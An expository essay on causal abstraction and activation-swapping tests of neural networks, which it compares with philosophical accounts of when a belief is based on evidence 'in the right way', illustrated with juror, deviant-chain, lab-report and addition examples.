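# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of whether a neural network's answer rests on the evidence in the right way

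## Reasons that cause a belief in the wrong way, and the idea of testing a network by swapping its activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system, such as a neural network with billions of numbers, carries out a simpler algorithm of perhaps three or four steps. The theory specifies what must match between the two. Researchers test for this match by running the network on one input, overwriting part of its internal state with the values that part takes on another input, and checking whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

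Passing many of these tests suggests that a network reaches its answers by the reasoning the algorithm describes, but an old problem in philosophy gives reason for caution. Evidence can cause a person to hold a belief that the person does not base on that evidence.

### Having a reason and believing for it

In an example from John Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, two jurors sit through the same trial. Both pay close attention, so both have good reason to believe that the defendant is guilty. Both come to believe it, and he is guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence she heard in court, while Miss Not believes it because the man looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. Since the two women have the same evidence and the same true belief, the difference must lie in how each woman's belief is connected to her evidence.

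Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, call this connection the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief exactly when the person holds the belief for that reason. The defendant's guilt is propositionally justified for both jurors, because both have good enough reasons to believe it. Only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, meaning that her believing is itself justified.

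Basing a belief on good evidence does not guarantee that second status. Turri adds the example of Miss Improper, who starts from the defendant's motive, his threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but concludes that he is guilty only because she has read in tea leaves that such facts make guilt likely. She bases her belief on the evidence but handles it badly, so believing for a reason does not require reasoning well.

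Most accounts of basing say that a person believes something for a reason when that reason causes or sustains the belief. Christopher Blake-Turner, in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* (2022), illustrates the main argument for this view with an example. He has three reasons to bring an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella goes with his outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. He brings it for the sake of the outfit. Something has to distinguish that reason from the other two, and the obvious candidate is that it caused him to bring the umbrella.

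Turri's *Believing For a Reason* also argues, on different grounds, that the reasons for which people believe are causes of their beliefs. Suppose you think that a juror convicted because of the eyewitness testimony, and then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether she believed in the man's guilt, or how strongly. You would stop calling it her reason. Reasons for which people believe therefore make a difference to their beliefs, and so are causes. Turri also argues that something must explain why a belief is based on one reason and not another. He imagines a butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye and also sees the reading on the scale, but forms his belief from only one of the two. Causation explains both points, and Turri argues that no non-causal theory so far proposed does. He admits that someone may still come up with one that does.

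Some philosophers reject the causal view altogether. In Keith Lehrer's 1971 counterexample, a superstitious lawyer's faith in fortune-telling cards convinces him that his client did not commit a murder. The lawyer later finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does. But the murder was so grisly that his wish to see the culprit caught stops the reasoning from affecting his belief, which the cards alone sustain. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could still know that his client was innocent, in which case a belief could rest on a reason that does not cause it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to credit him with knowledge. Most causal theorists side with Goldman, and it is hard to see how to argue further without relying on the intuition in dispute.

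### Sylvia and the spilled tea

Even if basing requires causation, causation is not enough for basing. The standard example is Alvin Plantinga's. A man (called Al in Turri's retelling) suddenly sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. The belief rattles him, he drops his cup of tea, the tea scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia causes the belief about the leg through a series of ordinary causes, but Al does not believe that his leg hurts on the evidence that Sylvia is there. Plantinga concludes, in the chapter *Coherentism* in the Gifford Archives, that being a cause of a belief does not make something its basis, although basing "involves a causal element of some sort".

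In a deviant causal chain, a reason causes a belief, but the person does not base the belief on that reason. Turri repeats another example, from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, in which Joe believes he is late for class, hurries, slips, lands on his back, sees birds in a tree and believes there are birds in the tree.

In both stories the first belief is no evidence for the last. But a reason can cause something in the wrong way even when it does support it, as Blake-Turner's email case shows. Diana has drafted a scathing reply that she does not mean to send, and her cursor is on the send button. She thinks how good it would feel to send it, her finger trembles with excitement, and the accidental click sends the email. Her thought gives her a reason to send the email and causes her to send it, but she does not send it for that reason. Aidan, who has the same thought and clicks deliberately,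 does.

These cases also show that a belief can depend on a supposed reason without being based on it. If Al had not believed that he saw Sylvia, he would have kept hold of his cup and would not now believe that his leg hurts. His belief about his leg therefore depends on his belief about Sylvia, even though he does not base the belief about his leg on it. A test that checks only for dependence would give the wrong result here.

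Causal theorists therefore require that the reason cause the belief "in the right way". This condition is hard to define because glitches in the brain, wishful thinking, strong emotion and many other things can make a reason cause a belief in the wrong way. Some philosophers require the reason to be a direct cause of the belief, while others require it to cause the belief through the person's ability to reason.

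### What it means to swap an activation

We can't observe how a juror gets from the evidence to her verdict. We can ask her why she convicted, but she may be mistaken. Asking a language model, a network that produces text, is no more reliable. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong explanation of why, and their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. In a second task, tuning the settings of a training run, the gap was about as large, but the models explained correctly more often than they succeeded. Two tasks are limited evidence for a general claim about language models, but they show that a fluent explanation can fail to match whatever produced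 the action.

Researchers can, however, inspect a network in a way that they can't inspect a juror. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a science of the mind in which researchers could record any activity in a brain and alter it at will. They point out that researchers can already do this with artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power.

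A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the results. An activation is a value that the network computes along the way for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. A language model has a list of activations at each layer for each position in the text.

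To ask what such a value does, we need a way to describe causes and effects inside a computation. A causal model does this with a set of variables and a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. The idea goes back to statistics in the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a small circuit with four inputs, *A*1 to *A*4, each 0 or 1. The variable *B*1 is 1 when *A*1 and *A*2 agree and 0 when they differ. *B*2 does the same for *A*3 and *A*4, and the output *C* is 1 when *B*1 and *B*2 agree. On the input 0, 1, 0, 1, neither pair agrees, so *B*1 and *B*2 are both 0, and *C* is 1.

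An intervention replaces the rule for a variable with a fixed value. If someone sets *B*2 to 1 in the circuit and leaves the inputs alone, *B*2 no longer depends on *A*3 and *A*4, but every other rule stays the same. *B*1 is still 0, so the two middle variables now disagree and *C* drops to 0. The change in *C* shows what difference *B*2 makes. A person set the value in this example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with no essential link to human action.

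A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are its activations and whose rules are the arithmetic of its layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, represents both the network and the algorithms it might be running as causal models. This makes it possible to compare the two by intervening on each and checking whether the effects agree.

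An interchange intervention is an intervention with a restriction on the value. The experimenter does not pick a number freely but uses the one that the variable takes on another input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the input on which the model runs the base, and the input that supplies the value the source. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

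1. The experimenter runs the network on the source, the Eiffel Tower prompt, and records the activation at one layer and one position. The network completes the sentence with "Paris".
2. The experimenter runs it on the base, the Colosseum prompt, and changes nothing. The network answers "Rome".
3. The experimenter runs it on the base again, but puts the recorded activation in place of the one that belongs there. The network computes everything downstream from this mixed state.

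If the third answer shifts towards "Paris", the swapped activation was enough to cause that shift on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer stays at "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts lies elsewhere. In the notation of *PLOT* (2026), a method for locating variables inside networks, the third run is N(*x*ᵇ; do(*s* ← *s*(*x*ˢ))), meaning that the network N runs on the base *x*ᵇ while the site *s* takes its value on the source *x*ˢ. Many researchers call this operation activation patching. Researchers learn little from a single swap, so they sweep across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

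### The lab report

A hypothetical network reads short lab reports, each with two test results. It should answer "infected" when both results are positive, and "not infected" otherwise. The results are labeled *R*1 and *R*2, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Some reports also contain the word "urgent", which is unrelated to whether the patient is infected.

Good reasoning here has one intermediate step, which computes *S* = (*R*1 and *R*2), the combined result of the two tests. It answers "infected" when *S* is 1. The imagined network instead computes *Z* = (*R*1 and *R*2) or "urgent", and answers "infected" when *Z* is 1.

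| *R*1 | *R*2 | *S* | *Z* without "urgent" | *Z* with "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary reports, those without the word "urgent", *Z* and *S* are always equal. The network answers all of these reports correctly, and the evidence causes its answers. If one of two positive results is changed to negative, the answer changes from "infected" to "not infected". But *Z*, the state through which the evidence acts, is not an assessment of the evidence. When *Z* is 1, either both tests are positive or somebody has written "urgent", and *Z* does not distinguish between the two.

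This case is more like Diana's than Al's, because the test results do support the answer they produce. The likeness is imperfect, though, because there is no trembling finger on the way from *R*1 and *R*2 to the answer. One could argue that on an ordinary report, where the word does not occur, the evidence produces the answer in the right way, and the network is at fault only in how it handles other reports. The opposite view is that a state which a stray word can switch on is not a verdict on the tests, even when the word is absent. Which view is correct depends on what "in the right way" requires.

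None of this assumes that a network has beliefs. Here, its "reasons" are the parts of the input that bear on the question, and its "answer" is its output. Chacón Sartori does something similar when he applies the basing relation to language models. He gives words such as "grounded" a functional meaning, which one can check without settling whether the model has any inner experience.

Suppose the base for a swap is a report with one positive and one negative result, the source is a report with two positives, and neither contains "urgent". Without a swap, the network answers "not infected" on the base. Under the good algorithm, giving *S* its value from the source should change the answer to "infected". The experimenter finds the state *Z* in the network and gives it its value from the source, and the answer becomes "infected" as predicted, although the network computes *Z* and not *S*. This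 leaves open whether any choice of prompts and swaps would distinguish this network from one that reasons well, and when a tester who didn't suspect the word "urgent" would make that choice.

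## What "in the right way" demands of a causal route

Testing whether evidence produced an answer in the right way requires a definition of the right way. Philosophers have tried to define it for people's beliefs. Kevin McCain's attempt comes closest to an experimenter's thinking, because he defines basing a belief on reasons by what would happen if someone intervened on those reasons.

### Direct causes and actual causes

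McCain adopts the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. The intervention must not affect Y except through X.

In McCain's example, Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device malfunctions, but a short circuit in the wiring gives off a spark, and the room burns. Let *D* stand for a working device, *W* for a short circuit in the wiring, *K* for a spark, *O* for oxygen and *F* for a fire, each 1 or 0. A short circuit makes a spark, so *K* = *W*. A fire needs oxygen and either a spark or a working device, so *F* = *O* and (*K* or *D*). In the story, *D* is 0 and every other variable is 1.

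X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if we can hold every other variable in the set at some value and still change Y by intervening on X. The device is a direct cause of the fire because, in a room with oxygen but no short circuit and no spark, switching *D* from 0 to 1 starts a fire. The short circuit is not a direct cause because it can start a fire only by making a spark, so intervening on it doesn't affect the fire once we fix whether there is a spark.

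Yet the short circuit helped to start this particular fire, and the device did not. Woodward's notion of an actual cause captures this difference. A path from X to Y is a chain of direct causes. The redundancy range of the variables off a path is every combination of their values that would leave Y at its actual value, given the actual value of X. X is an actual cause of Y if, for at least one path, changing X changes Y while the off-path variables are held at some combination in that range.

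The short circuit passes the test. *D* may be 0 or 1, since the spark would have started the fire either way, but *O* has to stay at 1. With *D* at 0 and *O* at 1, there would have been no fire without the short circuit. The device fails the test. Because it did not work, the fire needed both the spark and the oxygen, so both have to stay at 1, and the fire then starts whether or not the device works.

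The redundancy range matters when there is a backup. Suppose the device had also worked. Preventing the short circuit would then not have prevented the fire, so a simple comparison of the two situations would make the wiring seem irrelevant. Under the definition, we can first switch the device off, because the fire would still have happened. With the device off, the short circuit makes a difference to whether there is a fire.

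### McCain's three conditions

With these two notions, McCain defines what it takes for a person to base her belief that *p* on her reasons, in the sense that justified belief requires. The reasons are mental states of hers that justify *p*. The conditions, as they stand in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, come to this:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of her believing *p*.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of her believing *p*.
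3. If we hold all the reasons at their actual values and set every other direct cause of the belief to 0, she still believes *p*.

On McCain's view, the first two conditions, directness and actual causation, are enough for a belief to rest on something, whether good or bad. The third condition ensures that the person's reasons could sustain the belief on their own. McCain also rules out cases where the person has other evidence that cancels those reasons. Because the conditions apply at a particular time, someone can form a belief out of hope and later hold it on evidence.

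McCain's account depends on which variables go into the set. He includes the belief, the reasons and any other factor that may plausibly influence the belief. Most of these are mental states, because mental states are what can justify or undermine a belief. The set would also include wishful thinking where it plays a part, or a ray from Alpha Centauri that struck someone and made her believe something.

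### Butterflies, wishes and bad rules

In McCain's central case of a deviant chain, Sally has good reasons to believe *p*. They make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her believe *p*. If we hold the butterfly thought fixed, changing her reasons doesn't change her belief, so they are not direct causes of it. If we keep her reasons and remove the thought, the belief disappears, so the third condition fails too. Plantinga's case of the spilled tea is similar. If we hold the scalded leg fixed, changing whether the man believes he sees Sylvia doesn't change the resulting belief.

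Suppose Sally believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*", infers *q*, and then infers *t* from *q* and "if *q* then *t*". Her belief that *p* affects her belief that *t* only through *q*, so on McCain's account, which requires a direct effect, she does not base *t* on *p*. Most people, however, would call *p* one of her reasons for *t*. McCain replies that the justification of *t* still depends on *p*, because *t* is justified only if she is justified in believing *q*, and she bases *q* on *p*.

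This is a reasonable reply, but the distinction it draws depends little on the causal arrows. In both the butterfly case and the chain of inferences, a reason causes an intermediate state, which causes a belief. The cases differ because *q* supports *t*, whereas liking butterflies does not support *p*. Whether one thing supports another is a fact about evidence that no intervention on Sally would reveal.

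In McCain's next case, Sally's reasons are direct and actual causes of her belief, but the brain state that realises them (the physical state that her having those reasons consists in) acts through a strange neural pathway. One link in the pathway corresponds to no mental state. McCain still counts this as proper basing, since he thinks such oddities don't matter as long as the right mental states stand in the right causal relations. The link doesn't affect whether his conditions are met because no variable represents it. If he had included the neural states as variables, her reasons would no longer be direct causes.

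Sally's belief can also have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose she has a good reason to believe *p* and also badly wants *p* to be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. A simple test of dependence fails here, because she would believe *p* even without the reason. McCain's definition of an actual cause does better because it allows the wish to be set to 0. That value lies in the redundancy range, since the change leaves her belief the same, and with the wish at 0 the belief depends on the reason. The reason also meets the third condition, since it would sustain the belief alone. McCain therefore says that she bases her belief on her reason, even though wishful thinking also causes it. He adds that most ordinary believers would fail a stricter standard, because their beliefs often have some bad cause alongside the good ones.

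A person can also start from the right premises and reason badly. Sally believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but she concludes *q* by an invalid rule that happens to give *q* here. Suppose her reasons include her recognition that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from those premises to *q*, is a good way to reason. She does not use this recognition, so changing it would not change her belief, and it is not an actual cause. She would not hold the belief without the invalid rule, so the third condition fails as well.

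McCain allows for another reading, on which the two premises justify *q* by themselves and nobody needs to recognise a rule. He then sees no relevant difference between Sally and a good reasoner, and concludes that she bases her belief on her reasons. But this conclusion follows only if the invalid rule has no variable of its own, because if it had one, removing the rule would remove the belief. Whether Sally's belief counts as based on her reasons therefore depends on how finely we describe her reasoning.

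Three other cases bear on whether basing needs ordinary, one-way causation. In the first, Sally is doing a crossword, and her belief that one across is "acidic" rests partly on her belief that one down is "airplane", and vice versa. McCain answers that two playing cards can hold each other up, and that whatever explains the cards will explain the beliefs. Jonathan Kvanvig's example is a politician, Jim, who runs for Congress from irrational motives, knows it, and works out excellent reasons for running that still do not move him. Kvanvig thinks that Jim is now justified in running. McCain grants only that Jim now has reasons that could justify it, if he acted on them. The third case is Swamp-Sally, a duplicate of Sally created by lightning, whose mental states have no causal connections with one another. She cites *r* as her reason for *p* and gives up *p* when someone undermines *r*. But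 if undermining *r* makes her give up *p*, then her beliefs in *r* and *p* were already causally connected, or became so at that moment.

### Ann, Chet and whether evidence is ever a direct cause

Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, praises the framework but argues that a person can meet all three conditions and still hold a belief badly. In her first example, lightning strikes Ann and a lottery ticket appears at her feet. Ann comes to believe that there is a ticket at her feet and that, if there is, the lottery is rigged in her favour. She infers that it is rigged. The inference is valid and her premises directly cause the conclusion, but the conclusion is not justified because she was not justified in believing the premises.

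McCain requires that the beliefs among a person's reasons be well founded themselves. Flowerree answers that this leads to a regress, because every well-founded belief would need another behind it, and that the account would explain only how justification passes from one belief to the next. But the chain can end in experience if the requirement applies only to beliefs. In McCain's simplest case, Sally sees a red patch and believes that there is one. Her reason is an experience, which does not need to be well founded in the way that a belief does. Ann also seems to base her conclusion on her premises but to lack any right to those premises, so her case is more a problem for McCain's account of justified belief than for his account of basing.

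Chet's case is harder. While going through a hundred job applications, he concludes that an applicant named Trayvon has a poor file. He is right, since Trayvon has little experience and did not attend a prestigious school. But Chet would have judged the same file differently under a white-sounding name. He has no racist beliefs that he could call to mind, and race is not one of his premises, but it affects how he reads the evidence. Flowerree concludes that the direct and actual causes of this one belief do not show the fault, which appears only when we ask how Chet would have judged other applicants.

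One reply is to give Chet's bias its own variable, as McCain does with wishful thinking. Flowerree thinks this misdescribes the mind, because people have one mechanism for forming beliefs, which sometimes malfunctions, rather than a good mechanism and a separate bad one. Wishful thinking often works by distorting how strong the evidence looks.

McCain could avoid that dispute by adding a variable for Chet's awareness of the name, which is much less mysterious. It plausibly influences his belief, so it belongs in the set by McCain's own rule. If the name is changed while the contents of the file are held fixed, Chet no longer thinks the file is poor, so his belief fails the third condition. This works only if somebody thinks of including the name. It also doesn't help if the file is so bad that Chet would have rejected it under any name. His belief then meets all three conditions, and McCain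 would have to say, as he does about wishful thinking, that a bias that makes no difference on this occasion does not spoil the belief. Someone who cares about how Chet reasons in general will not accept that.

If the last objection is right, there may be no justified beliefs. People have evidence for many things they never consider, so evidence alone does not produce belief. Something must first make a person consider the question. Her evidence then makes it seem to her that *p*, and she believes *p* because she is disposed to believe what seems true to her. If we hold fixed both this seeming and this disposition, she will believe *p* whatever we do to the evidence. On this picture, evidence is never a direct cause of belief, just as the short circuit was not a direct cause of the fire.

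McCain could answer that directness is always relative to a set of variables, and leave the seeming out of the set. But he wants to include mental states that could justify the belief, and its seeming to someone that *p* could well justify believing *p*. He could instead include the seeming and treat it as the reason, with the evidence one step further back, as *p* is behind *t* in Sally's chain of inferences. The account stays consistent, but a juror then never bases her verdict on her knowledge of the fingerprints. I think this is the most serious of the three objections, because the same requirement excludes both the butterflies and the fingerprints.

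### Beliefs that manifest a habit of thought

Turri rejects the proposal that a reason causes a belief in the right way when it causes it directly. Electrical and chemical events may always come between an experience and a belief, and experiences are surely among our reasons. Ruling out only intervening mental states does not help either. Suppose Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and through a random malfunction in his brain this belief directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No other mental state comes in between, but the lettuce is not his reason for the prediction.

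Turri proposes that something is your reason for a belief if and only if its causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people tell you or reasoning by modus ponens. Something can happen because of a disposition without manifesting it. When a glass falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility. But if someone catches a falling carafe because it is fragile, its staying whole does not manifest its fragility, even though the fragility is why it was caught. Likewise, a microwave oven that catches fire may boil the water inside, but not by exercising its power to boil water.

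The man who spills his tea has no habit of taking Sylvia's presence as a sign that his leg hurts. He does have a habit of believing that he is in pain when he feels pain, and the last step in the chain manifests it. Turri replies that the whole relation between reason and belief must manifest a habit, not just one link. Turri would also judge Sally's strange neural pathway by a different standard from McCain's. She believes for those reasons if the pathway is how her brain carries out a stable habit, but not if it is a random quirk, however well the reasons support her belief, because their causing it would then manifest no habit of hers.

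A habit can be bad, so this is an account of basing, not of basing well. Miss Improper's tea leaves add a bad premise to her evidence, but in another of Turri's cases only the rule of inference is bad. Mr. Ponens and Mr. F. A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both conclude from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. Only Ponens has a justified belief, because he uses modus ponens, while Lacy uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises.

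Blake-Turner follows the philosophers Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan in drawing a stronger lesson from a similar case. Folami believes that if Ebele has carpooled to work, then Ebele's car is in the driveway. Folami sees the car and infers that Ebele carpooled. The inference has the invalid form "if A then B; B; therefore A", but the car is good evidence because carpooling best explains why it is there. On a Saturday the car would not be evidence of carpooling, but Folami would still have drawn the same conclusion. To believe something for a good reason, and not just for a reason that happens to be good, a person must believe it partly because the reason is good. One could try to rule out Folami's case by forbidding bad rules of inference, but Blake-Turner doubts that such fixes can rule out every lucky case.

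Critics question whether the dispositional approach explains anything, because we may already need to know which causal routes are deviant to tell when a belief manifests a disposition and when it merely fits one. In Blake-Turner's example, a fragile vase falls, and at the moment of impact a demon who hates fragile things shatters it with a ray. The vase shatters because it is fragile, but it does not manifest its fragility. Turri accepts that he has not defined manifestation. He treats it as a notion we already understand and use outside epistemology, which makes the puzzle about belief one instance of a general pattern. That is some progress, though it gives no procedure for deciding disputed cases. Another worry is that once a belief manifests the right disposition, it is unclear what a causal requirement would add.

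Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, also argues against how philosophers have used dispositions to exclude deviant causal chains. He starts from the difference between having good reasons and believing on their basis, gives his own dispositional account of both, and argues that it solves the problem of deviance.

### Taking the reason to support the belief

Ye raises a more specific objection in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Joe always runs when he believes that he is late for class, and always believes that he is running when he is. So he has a stable habit of believing that he is running whenever he believes that he is late. His belief that he is late causes the other belief through this habit, but it is not his reason for thinking that he is running. Turri could say that the habit is not cognitive, since it depends on Joe physically running.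 Ye replies that ordinary reasoning also passes through physical events, in the brain. This reply seems too quick to me, because the brain events may be what the reasoning consists in, whereas the running is a separate event that Joe then notices. But it is hard to find a principled way to decide what counts as cognitive. Keith Korcz, who requires every link in the chain to be a belief, another reason or an inference, admits that he cannot say exactly what counts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

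Ye thinks that deviance depends on why a reason causes a belief, whereas philosophers have looked for it in how the reason does so. On Ye's account, a person bases a belief that *p* on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because she believes that the reason supports *p*. When you press a mouse button and the cursor moves, the press triggers the movement, but it has this effect because engineers built the computer that way. Similarly, the reason triggers the belief that *p*, and her belief that the reason supports *p* allows it to do so.

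A reason and the view that it supports a belief can together cause that belief without the person holding it for that reason. Ye describes someone who thinks that the room is hot, and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. The two thoughts excite her, and the excitement makes her perspire. She feels the perspiration and believes that she is perspiring, but the heat is not her reason for believing it.

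A small change to the example creates a problem for Ye's account as well. Suppose she dreads perspiring in public, and the thought of the heat makes her nervous only because she takes heat to be a sign that she is perspiring. The nervousness makes her perspire, she feels it, and she forms the belief that she is perspiring. The thought of the heat now causes the belief because she takes it to support the belief, yet she still holds the belief because of what she feels. So even after asking why the causal route exists, we still need to ask which steps it passes through.

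The account does better on what makes basing proper. Ye adds that the belief about support must be justified. Lacy thinks that his premises support everything, so he has no good grounds for thinking that they support his conclusion, and his belief fails this test. The test also handles the case of a detective who concludes from strong evidence that Jack is the murderer, then learns that a drug in his coffee may have damaged his ability to reason. The fingerprints and testimony point to Jack as strongly as before, but the detective can no longer trust his judgement that they do, so he can no longer properly base his belief on them.

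This requirement threatens another regress, since a justified belief about support seems to need a reason, and a further belief about what that reason supports. Ye stops the regress at basic rules such as modus ponens, which we are justified in believing without basing them on anything. Small children are a greater difficulty, because they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of evidence. Ye answers that a belief about support can be simple and need not be conscious. On this account, if a two-year-old lacks even that, experience causes the child's belief in much the same brute way as Joe's lateness causes his belief that he is running, and there is no proper basing. Readers who think a two-year-old who sees a tree obviously has good grounds for believing there is one will see this as a reason to reject the account.

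### Davidson's doubt

Donald Davidson, who made the causal theory of action popular and introduced the phrase "in the right way", did not think anyone could say what it means. In his 1973 example, a climber wants to be rid of the man below him on the rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire causes him to loosen it, but he does not drop the man intentionally.

Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism about excluding deviant chains. If we could list conditions strict enough to exclude every such chain, we would have a law that an intentional action of a given kind always occurs under those conditions. Davidson thought that no strict laws connect attitudes with actions, because too many things can interfere and because we interpret a person's attitudes together and by standards of rationality. Some philosophers try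 to avoid this problem by allowing no gap between the mental cause and the start of the bodily movement. Keil objects that this rules out many plainly intentional actions, since a gap does no harm in normal cases. We need to know instead what must not happen in the gap.

The difference between normal and deviant causal chains lies in what somebody wanted, not in nature, just as the difference between a drug's main effects and side effects does not lie in its chemistry. But a plan does not settle every case in advance. Suppose a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Nothing in the gunman's plan excluded the pigs, because he never thought of them. Keil concludes that a deviant chain departs from the course of events the agent would have described if he had been able to spell out his intention more fully. The agent can do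 this only after the event, when he knows what there was to exclude.

Only part of this clearly applies to belief as well as action. A belief does not come with a plan, so the point about plans, with its example of the pigs, has no obvious counterpart. Davidson's worry about laws is also weaker against McCain, whose conditions openly use the word "cause" and classify a belief by its causes, without predicting when someone will form it. But the point about nature applies fully to belief. Someone has to supply the standard by which a route counts as wrong, whether by choosing the variables, deciding which habits are cognitive or saying what supports what.

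### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Who imposes it | Does it concern causal structure? |
|---|---|---|
| No other variable carries the whole effect of the reason on the belief | McCain | Yes, relative to the variables chosen |
| The reason made a difference on this occasion, once we allow for backups | McCain | Yes |
| The reasons would sustain the belief without its other direct causes | McCain | Yes |
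| The reasons support the belief, and any beliefs among them are well founded | McCain; Flowerree presses the point | Support does not; being well founded does in part |
| The person would treat the same evidence alike in other cases | Flowerree | Yes, but beyond the case at hand |
| The reason's causing the belief manifests a cognitive habit | Turri | Partly; manifestation stays undefined |
| The reason's being good helps to explain the belief | Blake-Turner, after Lord and Sylvan | Partly; what makes a reason good does not |
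| The reason causes the belief because the person takes it to support the belief | Ye | Yes, together with what the person believes |
| For proper basing, she is justified in taking it to support the belief | Ye | No |

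## Writing the reasoning down as a causal model and testing it with swaps

Whether a belief meets McCain's conditions often depends on which variables go into the model. Anyone who tests a neural network must also choose variables before the first test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, divide the work into three stages. The tester writes down a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, looks for the parts of the network that correspond to the model's variables, and uses swaps to check whether those parts have the effects that the variables have in the model.

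### Variables, rules and places in the network

Take a network that reads three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and always outputs their correct sum. Perhaps it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Written as a high-level model, meaning a causal model of the reasoning that the network is supposed to carry out, this hypothesis needs one variable between the inputs and the output *O*:

*P* = *X* + *Y*, and *O* = *P* + *Z*.

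The network might also work in other ways. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the alternatives in the same form and change only the rules. *P* could be *Y* + *Z*, with *X* added later. It could be *X* alone, if the network has not yet added anything at that stage, or the full sum, which the output then repeats. All four models give the right answer to every sum, so the network's ordinary answers are not evidence for one over another. Pîslar and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many algorithms, because one can always add useless steps.

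The tester also has to specify which part of the network stands for which variable, using an alignment map. The map assigns each high-level variable its own group of activations. The groups do not overlap, and any remaining activations are left out. The alignment also maps the activations in each group to values of its variable, so that a certain list of numbers means *P* = 9, for example.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand to show such a map. It performs the same task as the circuit with *B*1 and *B*2, but on shapes instead of 0s and 1s. Four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for whether the first two shapes agree, and the other four stand for whether the last two agree. Two output neurons stand for the answer, which is "true" if the first is more active than the second. The map ignores the second hidden layer. In a trained network, nobody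 knows the right groups beforehand, so researchers usually have to learn the map.

### The matching condition

The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two still match when someone intervenes on them. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, which includes giving it an input, and let N(*i*) be the values that all the network's variables then take. Let H(*j*) be the same for an intervention *j* on the high-level model. The alignment map supplies two translations: τ turns the network's values into high-level values, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The condition is

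τ(N(*i*)) = H(ω(*i*)), for every intervention *i* that ω can translate.

For the abstraction to hold, intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the high-level model. Exact agreement is rare in practice, so researchers measure how often the two results agree over a collection of interventions, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes.

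This test requires more than finding the right information inside the network. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations. But a probe can succeed at a location that has no effect on the output, where a swap would leave every answer unchanged. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a network in which this happens.

The condition also allows the high-level model to ignore some activations, treat a group of others as one variable, and count many different settings of that group as the same value. A network in which every neuron affects every neuron of the next layer can therefore have an abstraction with only a few arrows. This makes the abstraction readable, but a deviant route may run through the activations it ignores.

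### A swap, step by step

Let the base be 1 + 2 + 3, which gives 6, and the source 4 + 5 + 7, which gives 16. The hypothesis is that a certain location in the network holds *X* + *Y*.

1. The tester runs the high-level model on the source and notes that *P* is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. The tester runs the high-level model on the base with *P* fixed at 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
3. The tester makes the same swap in the network, moving the activations at the location from the source run to the base run, and compares the answer with the prediction.

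The other three models predict different answers for the same swap:

| What the location holds | Its value on the source | What the base still contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* + *Y* | 9 | *Z* = 3 | 12 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 12 | *X* = 1 | 13 |
| *X* | 4 | *Y* + *Z* = 5 | 9 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 16 | nothing | 16 |

If the network doesn't use the location, the answer stays at 6. So the four models, which give the same answer to every ordinary sum, give four different answers after one swap.

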